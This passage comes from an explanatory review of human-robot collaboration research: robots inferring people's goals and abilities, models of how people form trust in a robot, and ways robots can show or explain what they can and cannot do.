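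A robot that estimated both the person's goal and her abilities helped complete 41.9% of tasks, compared with 37.4% for one trained without the ability estimate. The gain was modest, and the robot with the ability estimate took slightly more steps on average. After further training that penalised it for doing jobs the person could do herself, it helped complete 48.3%. A different planner that knew her true goal reached 59.3%.

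The network learned from recordings labelled with the person's true goals and abilities. A simulator can provide these labels, but in a real home they may be unknown.

### Acting on false beliefs

A person's actions can also mislead the robot about what she wants when she misjudges their effects. Someone who underestimates how slippery a road is may skid off it without wanting to. Likewise, a shopper who leaves the sweets behind may want them but wrongly expect the robot to pick them up.

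*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that starts with a person doing tasks whose goals are known. It assumes her behaviour makes sense given what she believes her actions will do, estimates those beliefs, and uses them to infer her goals in other tasks.

Watching a person do one task with a known goal is not enough to infer what she believes her actions do. Any action makes sense for a person trying to reach a flag if she believes that every action leads there. Tasks with flags in different places rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to account for her behaviour in all of them. The method can also favour beliefs close to the truth.

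Knowing some of the goals helped a lot. In a simulated grid world, a competing method that tried to learn goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

They also tested their method with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a task with a known goal. The program inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and replaced that action with one that would take the craft there.

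With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The players' true beliefs were unknown, so this improvement is only indirect evidence that the program inferred them correctly.

A shopping robot could use the same approach by starting with a practice round in which it knows the list. In the invented example, if the robot knew that the shopper had list A, the probability that she can't lift the bottle would rise to 80%, instead of 62%, after she took one cup, and to 94% after she took a second. The robot would still have to consider whether she was leaving the bottle for it to fetch.

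### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by describing a person as a planner p that turns what she wants, a reward function R, into what she does, a policy π:

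p(R) = π

The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's mistakes and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Watching the person in more situations does not help identify her reward function, because such a planner can match her behaviour there too.

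Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Suppose a shopper keeps taking green cups. She may want them and be good at getting what she wants, she may want to avoid them and be as bad as possible at it, or she may have no preference and take them regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

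They also argue, without formal proof, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be longer than some of the absurd explanations. They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

The proof concerns errors in planning. Physical ability is easier to infer because an attempt to lift a bottle has a visible result, whatever the person wants. But if she never tries to lift it, the robot has only her choices as evidence and faces much the same problem.

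### Assumptions that make inference possible

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the proof and ask which extra assumptions would be enough. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that she plans almost optimally or that the program knows her goals in some of the tasks.

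They tested these ideas with simulated people moving through grids, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network modelled how each person planned, and the program used that model to infer what the person wanted. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent earned by acting on those inferences, averaged over all the simulated people.

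| How the program modelled planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started from optimal planning, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Assumed that people were noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed that people were optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned it with no known goals or starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows how badly inference can fail without an assumption about competence or some known goals. Learning a person's biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. For simulated people who planned optimally, the program earned 86.9% after learning from known goals, compared with 98.1% when it used an exact model of their planning. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than one person at home would be likely to give a robot.

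The shopping robot avoids the problem by assuming that the shopper is trying to complete one of a fixed set of lists, so it never considers that she might be trying to fill the basket with the wrong items. Strong assumptions like this remain common. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) observes that existing goal-inference methods for unprompted help take the person's policy as given instead of learning it.

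Outside robotics, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' choices in a game with several rounds to estimate what the models prefer and how they make decisions. The method treats preferences and decision-making as independent at first, but its estimates of them can become linked with more choices, as with the shopper's list and her ability in the invented example. It still relies on assumptions about the rules of the game and how the other player behaves.

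### How people make these judgements

People often agree about what someone wants and how sensibly that person is pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. But these assumptions are not universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A robot that copied one group's judgements could misread people from another.

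Du and colleagues cite a 2006 study of infants and young chimpanzees by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello as evidence that, from a young age, people can watch someone fail at a task and work out how to help. Useful help depends on what the person was trying to do as well as what went wrong.

Some models of human judgement use the same kind of joint inference as the table of lists and abilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who is unsure of both a person's goal and the state of the world, which the person knows. The observer considers every combination of goal and world state and gives more weight to those that make the person's actions likely.

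*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) asked people to predict the choices of artificial agents in order to test how people learn others' preferences. A Bayesian model that allowed for a continuous range of preferences matched their predictions better than non-Bayesian models or a model that sorted the agents into a few types. This supports the idea that people infer preferences in a roughly Bayesian way, but it is only indirect evidence of how they tell whether someone can't do something or doesn't want to.

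## How people form beliefs about what a robot can do

While the robot works out what the shopper wants and can do, she forms a belief about what the robot can do. She starts with a guess and revises it as she watches the robot work. The robot cannot see this belief, so its program has to keep an estimate of it, φ.

### First impressions

Most people have never worked with a robot, so they base their expectations on films or on comparisons with something familiar, such as a person. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, note that people are especially likely to compare a robot with a person when it looks or behaves like one. This comparison is often misleading, because robots and people are good at different things. For example, few people would guess that the robot in the shopping task can lift every bottle of cleaning agent but cannot lift any sweets.

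Cha and colleagues showed people two videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal from a kitchen. One robot took 2.3 minutes and the other took half as long. Viewers then rated how capable each robot was of doing 14 household jobs, such as laundry and taking out the trash. The slow robot scored 3.66 out of 7 on average and the fast one 4.00, but the difference was not significant. Viewers noticed the extra speed, but some said the robot was still too slow, and others said speed had no bearing on the other jobs. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

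Speech, by contrast, led people to expect too much. In a second set of videos, the robot either delivered the meal or dropped it. In some videos it stayed silent, and in others it warned a man nearby that it was about to move, chatted to him about a basketball game, or did both. Viewers rated a talking robot higher for physical jobs, especially if it made small talk, although its physical abilities were the same. Cha and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see human qualities in machines that behave like humans.

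People can also underestimate a robot when a mistake could cause damage. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019), people cleared a table with a robot arm that could handle everything on it. Some stopped the arm from moving a wine glass because they were afraid it would fall and break.

### Counting the robot's successes and failures

Lee and colleagues' planner treats the shopper as a Bayesian learner who counts the robot's successes and failures with each kind of item, just as the robot counts hers. If her starting counts for sweets are 2 successes and 1 failure, she expects the robot to succeed 67% of the time. Her estimate falls to 50% after one failed attempt and 40% after two.

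The robot now has to track the counts behind someone else's belief. It sees the same attempts she does, so it can calculate her belief exactly if it knows her starting counts and she updates them this way. Both conditions are doubtful. The studies of first impressions show that starting expectations depend on things as irrelevant as small talk.

Counting also predicts that early attempts matter most. For someone who starts with one success and one failure, the next success raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, while the fifth in a row raises it only from 83% to 86%. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in their table-clearing study, where a success in the first two steps raised trust more than the same success later.

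### Trust as a hidden state

Chen and colleagues did not assume that people follow Bayes' rule. They measured how trust changes and built a planner around the results. Their model, the trust-POMDP, represents trust as a single number T from 1 to 7, which the robot cannot see and must infer. After each step, trust becomes

T′ = a × T + c + random variation

where a and c depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or never got to finish because the person took over.

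In their task, the robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes over. The team earns or loses points as follows.

| | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model converts trust into a probability b that the person expects the robot to succeed with that object. It then calculates the chance that she lets the robot continue:

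P(let it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

If she thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely, letting it try is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points on average, and the model gives an 86% chance that she lets it try. If she thinks the chance of success is 60%, the average is −1.8 points, and the chance that she lets it try falls to 14%. She loses no points if the robot fails with a bottle, so the same drop in confidence lowers the chance that she lets it try only from 71% to 65%.

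Chen and colleagues fit the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to take over, and rated their trust after every step. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. A model that included trust predicted people's choices slightly better than one that ignored it, but it also had more parameters to adjust, so the improvement is weak evidence that trust drives the choices.

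The experiments that followed give stronger support. A robot that ignored trust went first for the glass, the most valuable object. The trust-POMDP robot started with the three bottles, which people let it take even if they had doubts, and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded when people let them try. Among 201 people online, those working with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. Among 20 people working with a real robot arm, those with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Their teams earned significantly more points in both experiments.

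Trust rose similarly with both robots. The trust-POMDP robot's advantage came from the order of its actions, because it had already shown what it could do before it reached for the glass. These robots never failed, so extra trust could only help. But in a simulation where the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time, a planner that maximised trust averaged −1.67 points, while one that maximised points averaged −1.33.

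### From one task to another

A single trust number poorly describes a robot that is good at some jobs and bad at others. Separate counts for each job generalize too little, because watching the robot lift bottles would not change what the shopper expected it to do with sweets.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how far people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. They asked 32 people to rate, from 1 to 7, their trust that a robot could do three tasks. The participants then watched it succeed or fail at two other tasks and rated the three again. The robot was either a Fetch robot, which picked up household objects or moved around a room, or a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked or dealt with junctions and merging lanes.

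After people watched the Fetch robot, their trust in it to do a task of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points on average from their trust in it to do the task they had seen. For a task of the other kind, the difference was 1.78 points. People also adjusted their ratings for the other kind of task, but by less than for the same kind.

When people saw the robot succeed at a task, their trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, their trust in the robot to do an easier task ended up 1.25 points from their trust in it to do the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Distrust after a failure seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, though the evidence for this was weaker. One participant saw the robot fail to get around a stationary object and concluded that it could not follow a moving one.

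To predict these patterns, Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function that gives each task its own value. One version of their model still assumes that people are Bayesian. It places tasks on a kind of map, using their descriptions in words, and gives two tasks at distance d a similarity of

exp(−d²)

Tasks 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, so seeing the robot succeed at one strongly affects trust in the other. Tasks 2 apart have a similarity of 0.02, so there is almost no effect. The model can also set initial trust low for tasks that look difficult, so it takes more evidence from other tasks for a person to trust the robot with them.

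A second version uses a neural network to learn how trust changes, without assuming Bayes' rule, and a third combines the two approaches. All three predicted trust better than earlier models did, both for new tasks and for new people. The combined version predicted trust best, which suggests that Bayes' rule captures only part of how people learn about robots.

Generalising is sensible, but it could mislead the shopper. A heavy bottle looks harder to lift than a sweet, so she may take the robot's success with bottles as evidence that it can manage sweets. A planner that keeps separate counts for bottles and sweets would miss this mistake.

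### Ability and intention

People may believe a robot can do a job and still not want it to, because they doubt it will do the job the way they would. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) studied both judgments with 400 people online. On each mission, a simulated drone had to choose between two locations. Participants could leave the choice to the drone or give up three points to choose themselves.

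The drone was either good or bad at working in poor weather, and either preferred safe choices or took risks for a larger reward. Participants watched it search for targets over five missions, then decided whether to trust it with mapping and firefighting, without seeing results for either task. Mapping required the same skill as searching, while firefighting involved the same kind of choice between safety and reward.

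People selectively applied what they had learned. Their estimates of the drone's ability changed less between searching and mapping than between searching and firefighting. The reverse was true of their estimates of its attitude to risk. The differences were small but statistically significant.

People's estimates of the drone's ability and intention both helped predict whether they left the choice to it. Participants who preferred the riskier option delegated more to a drone they thought liked risk, while cautious participants delegated less to it. A model that used only self-reported trust predicted these decisions less well than one that also included ability and intention. Removing intention from the full model worsened its predictions more than removing ability did.

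Software made all of the drone's choices, but half of the participants believed that another person was making them. These participants reported more trust than those who knew they were working with a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

Lee and colleagues' φ covers only ability. Suppose the shopper thinks the robot has misread her list and starts taking green cups herself, although she knows it can pick them up. A planner that models only ability could wrongly infer that she thinks it can't.

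### Learning the robot's limits by working with it

In the drone study, people learned mainly by watching. When a person works with a robot, she also learns how to change her behaviour to suit it. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* as a repeated game in which both players receive the same reward, but only the robot knows the reward for each pair of actions.

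In their experiment, a person puts two cups in a blue bin while a robot arm tries to put two bottles in a red one. The arm has two limitations that nobody tells her about. It has no information about the position of a green bin, so when it reaches for the nearest bottle, it knocks the blue bin off the table, along with the cups. It also cannot lift the farther bottle until she pours out the water.

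If the arm does nothing, the team clears two objects. If it goes for the nearest bottle, they clear one, or three if she knows to move a bin out of the way. If it goes for both bottles, they clear none, or four if she knows to move a bin and empty the farther bottle.

In the model, when the robot tries an action, the person has a 90% chance of learning the best response to that action and learns nothing about the robot's other actions. In an alternative model, one attempt can teach her the best response to every action the robot might take. The table shows the expected number of objects the team clears over three rounds under each model, calculated from the payoffs above.

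| Robot's plan | She learns only about what it tries | She can learn everything from one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Nearest bottle every time | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Both bottles every time | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Nearest bottle once, then both | 4.6 | 8.6 |

A robot using the first assumption goes for both bottles from the start, even though the first round will probably fail. A robot using the alternative starts with the nearest bottle, expecting her to work out that the other one is too heavy.

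In tests with 60 people, the first assumption led to 42% more reward when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when an experimenter asked the person after each round. When the robot had to infer this and had tried only the nearest bottle, six of the ten participants did not empty the other bottle in the next round. This fits Soh and colleagues' finding that people generalise most between similar tasks, since knocking over a bin reveals little about how much an arm can lift.

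After seeing the robot fail with both bottles, only 73% of participants knew what to do in the next round, compared with the 90% assumed in the model. By the third round, all of them knew.

Nikolaidis and colleagues model learning as all or nothing, while with counting, it is gradual. All-or-nothing learning suits a fixed limit such as motor strength, especially because participants also saw a message that the motors had exceeded their limits. Counting is better suited to the yellow cups, where the robot succeeds 80% of the time and a single failure is weak evidence of its ability.

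### Uneven responses to success and failure

Researchers often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. The counting model can produce this unevenness even though a success and a failure each add 1. Someone with counts of 8 successes and 2 failures has an estimate of 80%. One more success raises it to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. For someone who starts at 20%, with 2 successes and 8 failures, a success has the larger effect. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people with higher trust lost more trust after a failure and gained less after a success.

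Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, looked for differences between people. They asked 51 participants to supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

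The researchers fitted an equation of this form to the reports:

new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + constant

Performance here means how quickly the swarm has recently been finding survivors compared with its longer-term record. The equation has one set of values for good periods and another for bad ones. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust moves toward its resting level. Williams and colleagues sorted people into three types by their values of A.

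| Type | Share of people | How trust moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | At a similar speed in good and bad periods |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | About four times as fast in bad periods |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | About seven times as fast in good periods |

These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people. That adds up to 49, so two participants seem to be missing from the groups.

The labels are less informative than they sound. According to the ambivalent group's values of B, a drop in performance affected their trust about 2.7 times as much as an equal improvement. For the pessimistic group, B was negative, so the equation predicts that better performance slightly lowers their trust. That is hard to explain as any kind of learning, and may mean that the equation describes this group poorly. Participants also controlled the formation, so they may have blamed themselves for some of the periods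 of poor performance.

The different types do not by themselves rule out counting. A bad period can lower high expectations more than low ones, so someone who expects a lot of the swarm could look like a pessimist, and someone who expects little could look like an optimist. Counting would produce even the ambivalent group's ratio of 2.7 in a person whose estimate was about 73%. A better test would compare people with the same level of trust and the same amount of experience.

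Other results are harder to explain if people only count the robot's successes and failures. In Chen and colleagues' data, trust sometimes fell slightly when a person took over, although the robot had neither succeeded nor failed. Soh and colleagues' participants also changed how much they trusted the robot with tasks they had not seen it attempt.

Personalising the model is also difficult. Williams and colleagues fitted their equation to one session and tested it on another. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a shared model had a smaller worst-case error than models fitted to individuals. The researchers attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions. A robot may therefore do better to identify the broad type a new partner resembles than to build a detailed model of her from a single session.

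### Reading the belief from what people do

Participants in these studies could report their trust on a questionnaire, but filling one in after every bottle would interrupt the shopping. A robot at work usually has to infer what a person believes it can do from how much she relies on it. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that much of what robotics researchers call trust is reliance, because a robot can disappoint a person but not betray her.

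The robot again uses Bayes' rule to infer what the person thinks it can do. Suppose the robot in the table-clearing task thinks the person is equally likely to put its chance of success at 90% or 60%. If she lets it take the wine glass, the probability that her estimate is 90% rises from 50% to 86%. If she lets it take a bottle, the probability rises only to 52%, because most people would let it take a bottle with either estimate.

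The robot therefore learns more about a person's trust by handling risky objects, but the loss is greater if it fails. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the robot started with the fish can, which carries a moderate risk, and judged the person's trust by whether she took over.

People also take over from a robot for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a video study, found that some people trusted the robot but still preferred to do the task themselves. A robot that treated every intervention as a sign of doubt would underestimate how much these people trusted it.

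Delegation is just as ambiguous. In the drone study, leaving the choice to the drone saved three points, so some people may have delegated despite their doubts. Xie and colleagues review earlier research on automation, which found that operators were more likely to rely on a machine when they trusted it more than themselves. The shopper may leave a bottle to the robot because she is sure it can lift it, or only because she knows she can't.

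Whether a person accepts the robot's advice or corrections (compliance) can also depend on the situation. In Natarajan and colleagues' frozen-lake game, players could identify slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy was 75% everywhere. A sensible player would often overrule the robot in clear areas and follow it in fog, without changing her opinion of it.

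A rough estimate of whether a person would accept the robot's help was still useful, and 68% of the 25 people in the final analysis preferred the robot that adapted to them over the alternatives. The robot needed only this estimate to decide when to step in. To decide whether to correct a person's belief about what it can do, it would need information about why that person accepts or refuses help.

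A person can take the right action without knowing the robot's limits. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiment, three of 11 participants emptied the farther bottle in the first round, before the robot had failed to lift it. They did so because they had time, not because they knew about the weak motors. A robot that judged by their actions would have concluded that they already understood its limits.

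A change in behaviour can help separate the explanations. If the shopper ignores the sweets until she sees the robot fail to pick one up, then starts taking them herself, she probably wanted them all along and had been leaving them to the robot. If she still ignores them after the failure, it becomes more likely that they are not on her list.

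## Showing people what the robot can and cannot do

A shopper who wrongly expects the robot to pick up sweets may keep expecting it until she sees the robot try. The robot can correct her sooner by reaching for a sweet even though it will fail. Lee and colleagues call this a teaching action, which one partner chooses partly to show the other what it can or cannot do. In their model, either partner can fail on purpose for this reason.

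A failure can be hard to interpret, though. If the gripper comes up empty, the shopper may not know whether the robot can't hold sweets at all or just missed this time. If the arm stops early, she may not even know what it was reaching for.

### Motions that express inability

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. Suppose a robot arm grips a cup that is too heavy for it. If the arm simply stops, an onlooker sees a hand resting on a cup. With this method, the hand stays on the cup while the rest of the arm makes the movement the hand would have made. The elbow rises, so the robot appears to strain upward.

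The program starts with two points: x_f, where the hand can go no further, and x_d, where it should have ended up. It then searches for the best sequence of arm positions, ξ (xi):

ξ* = argmin [ c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖² ]

The hand must stay at x_f throughout, and the arm must not hit anything. The second term adds up the changes from one position to the next, so it favours smooth movement, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. The first term is lower when the rest of the arm imitates the missing movement well:

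c(ξ) = Σ d(v, w), where d(v, w) = −‖v‖ × ‖w‖ × (cos A)ᵏ

Here w is the movement from x_f to x_d, v is the movement of another point on the robot, and A is the angle between them. The sum covers the elbow, the shoulder and the base. k sets how much direction matters compared with size. Suppose w points straight up, and the elbow could move either 10 centimetres straight up or 20 centimetres at 60 degrees from vertical. With k at 1, the two elbow movements score the same. With k at 3, the value in Kwon and colleagues' user studies, the vertical movement scores four times as well.

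They also tried more obvious kinds of imitation, which could be confusing. When the robot's joints bent as they would in a successful lift, its elbow went down. When each part of the arm moved as it would in a successful push, the robot swung sideways. Copying the hand's movement produced clear motions for all five tasks, including pulling at a locked cabinet and pushing a shelf that would not move.

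Kwon and colleagues tested the motions on videos of a simulated PR2, a research robot with two arms. In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, viewers found the motion clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned at a moderate speed, and did this three times. In the main study, half of the 120 participants saw the expressive motion, and the other half saw a robot that kept returning to the point of failure and backing away.

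| | Repeated failure | Expressive motion |
|---|---|---|
| People who identified the correct goal from four options | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct goal | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Average rank of the correct cause, out of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of 3, so people learned almost nothing about the cause from watching repeated failures. The expressive motion helped, but many people still ranked another cause first. One option was that the robot was not strong enough, which Kwon and colleagues considered a plausible reading that their method could not rule out. Someone who sees the robot strain at a locked door handle may therefore wrongly conclude that it is too weak to turn any handle.

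Participants considered the expressive robot more trustworthy and were more willing to help it, although it failed just as completely as the other robot. They did not then work with it, so the study does not show whether they would have divided a task better.

The method also covers only failures where the hand cannot move any further. It cannot show that a robot is unable to grasp or see something, so it would not help the shopping robot if its gripper could not hold sweets. Such limits need other signals. For example, people may assume that a robot sees as wide an area as they do. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) proposes four visual indicators of a robot's true field of view, ranging from designs around its eyes and head to markings in the workspace.

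### Demonstrating what the robot can reach

The robot can also show what it can do. *Show Me What You Can Do* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) focuses on reach, because someone who knows how far an arm extends can work out which objects to leave for the robot in many different tasks. Its method, reachability-expressive motion planning, chooses each demonstration based on what the viewer has probably learned from earlier ones.

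The program keeps an estimate b(x) of how likely the viewer thinks it is that the hand can reach each point x. After a demonstration, it updates the estimate:

new b(x) ∝ old b(x) × exp(−γ × distance²)

The distance is from x to the nearest point on the hand's path, and γ sets how quickly the viewer's confidence falls away from that path. To plan the next demonstration, the program looks for a smooth path with a low value of

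α × Σ exp(β × (b(x) − f(x)))

where the sum covers the points that the hand passes through, and f(x) is 1 if the robot can reach x and 0 if it can't. The number α sets the weight of this cost against smoothness. With β at 2, a point that the viewer thinks is 20% likely to be reachable costs about a quarter as much as one she puts at 90%. The path therefore bends toward places where she underestimates the robot.

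The hand can pass only through points it can reach, so f(x) is always 1 along the path. A viewer who overestimates the robot's reach can therefore correct the mistake only by noticing where the hand never goes. In the model of the viewer, the estimate also falls for places the hand visited earlier when a new demonstration goes elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues tested the method online with 202 people and three simulated robots: two simple two-link arms and a PR2 using its right arm. Participants watched four demonstrations by each robot and then marked the points they thought it could reach. Some saw motion planned with the new method. Others saw either ordinary motion, planned as if the viewer's beliefs never changed, or a sweep in which the hand visited one part of its reachable area after another.

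Each person's score was the number of points she correctly marked as reachable, divided by the number of points that were marked, actually reachable, or both. If the robot could reach 10 points and she marked 10, eight of them correctly, she would score 8/12, or 67%. On average, scores with the new method were 65% higher than with ordinary motion and 32% higher than with the sweep.

Each participant then cleared four objects from a table with the robot, which could reach only two of them. The team earned the maximum of two points if the person took the objects that the robot couldn't reach, and nothing otherwise. Teams did better after the new demonstrations than after ordinary motion, but not significantly better than after the sweep. With only four objects, a rough idea of the robot's reach may often have been enough. Across all participants, more accurate estimates correlated modestly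 with higher rewards (r = 0.203).

People were poor judges of what they had learned. They rated the robot's reach as easier to understand after ordinary motion than after the sweep, although they learned more from the sweep. Their ratings of how much they could rely on the robot were almost unrelated to how well they relied on it in the task (r = 0.019). To find out whether a demonstration has worked, researchers therefore need to test what people know or watch what they do. The robots in this study moved only in a flat plane on a screen, and reach is harder to judge in three dimensions.

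### Saying what the robot can do

A robot can tell people about abilities that it has no obvious motion to demonstrate. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) set up a restaurant in a kitchen laboratory, where a humanoid robot called ARI seated guests and took their orders. They recruited 120 people and analysed data from 113, each of whom had three conversations with one of three versions of the robot.

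When the basic version failed to understand, it apologised and repeated its question. The reactive version also explained what it had heard and what it had expected to hear. The proactive version began by telling guests that it would seat them and take their order, that it might have trouble understanding, and that they should repeat anything it missed. The table shows average ratings after the first conversation.

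| | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Willingness to use it again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

Reimann and colleagues report that people enjoyed the proactive version significantly more than the basic one and were significantly more willing to use it again. However, the test statistic they give for willingness (F = 1.48) is too small to be significant, so the result for enjoyment is more reliable. Ease of use and trust did not differ significantly between the two versions.

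In the first conversation, guests also said more to the proactive robot, averaging 4.63 words per turn compared with 3.92 for the basic version. They gave fewer one-word answers across all three conversations. The robot could handle longer sentences, so these guests may have had a more accurate idea of its abilities. In the lowest-rated conversations, guests who had heard the introduction tended to repeat themselves when the robot did not hear them, while guests of the basic robot often waited in confusion. The study did not directly test what people believed the robot could do.

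The reactive version had a built-in weakness because the robot could explain only the problems it detected, so it stayed silent when it heard nothing. It may also have had more misunderstandings by chance. In a random sample of ten conversations per version, Reimann and colleagues counted seven serious misunderstandings with the reactive robot and three with the basic one.

A general introduction to a robot cannot address every mistaken belief a user might have about it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that explains specific differences between the user's understanding of the robot and the robot's own model of itself. Its program stores information about nearby objects and each action's requirements and effects. This information could help a robot distinguish "I can't see the mug" from "I can't lift the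 mug", which matters because the user could solve the first problem by moving whatever is blocking the robot's view.

### Admitting a failure

A robot can also explain itself after something has gone wrong. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' puzzle study, the robot failed in three of the six puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece. Each participant experienced three responses to these failures, one per failed puzzle:

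- With no awareness, the robot carried on without comment.
- With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
- With full awareness, it said what had gone wrong and apologised. It also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or dropped a piece.

People's average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 after a puzzle without failures to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. Their trust did not differ significantly between the partially and fully aware robots, although only the fully aware robot corrected its own mistake. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the acknowledgement.

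People's comments help explain the difference. After the robot failed without comment, one participant said, "I didn't know what I should do next." Another thought the misplaced piece meant they had misread the puzzle. People disagreed about partial awareness. Some liked working out the problem together, while others thought the robot should have fixed it alone.

Acknowledging the freeze made no significant difference. Many participants had taken it for normal processing time, and Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that mentioning it may have made a tolerable pause seem like a failure. They also found that people who had seen two different kinds of failure rated the robot as less intelligent than those who had seen the same kind twice. Different failures may make the whole robot seem unreliable, rather than just one part of it.

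People can trust a robot more without having more accurate beliefs about it. The researchers asked participants how reliable and competent the robot seemed, but did not ask them to predict what it would do next. An explanation can improve such predictions if it distinguishes a one-time mistake from a lasting limit. A robot that says it did not close its gripper properly will probably succeed next time, while one that says its gripper cannot hold sweets will fail again. Someone who only counted successes and failures would treat both cases the same way.

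### Structured first sessions

Most people now learn a robot's limits by chance. Pagliarani and colleagues compare this with partly automated cars, whose drivers learn what the system can't do by watching it fail in the first few drives. They propose "capability onboarding", in which new users would experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. With the shopping robot, users might watch it lift a bottle, fail to pick up a sweet, and try to get several yellow cups.

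A demonstration would need several cups because the robot sometimes fails with them. Pagliarani and colleagues want people to distinguish between levels of ability, and give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects 60% or 90% of the time. They also warn against extending trust from one job to another, such as by assuming that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely.

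They also suggest that manufacturers agree on shared signals for abilities and limits, like traffic signals, so that people would not have to learn a new set for each robot. Manufacturers may have little reason to cooperate, since expressive faces, soft materials and carefully edited videos often help sell home robots, and all of these raise expectations before anyone has seen what the robot can do.

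The proposal is untested, and one session would not be enough. A robot may improve after a software update or get worse as its parts wear out, while its user still believes what she learned on the first day. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people's estimates with the robot's measured abilities over repeated use, and recording overestimates and underestimates separately. They also want researchers to measure how often people step in or avoid using the robot, since people may rely on a machine they say they don't trust.

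### The price of a lesson

Teaching takes time that the robot could spend on the task. In the shopping task, every deliberate failure uses one of the robot's six turns. If the list contains six bottles of cleaning agent, using even one turn for a lesson about sweets makes the list impossible to complete.

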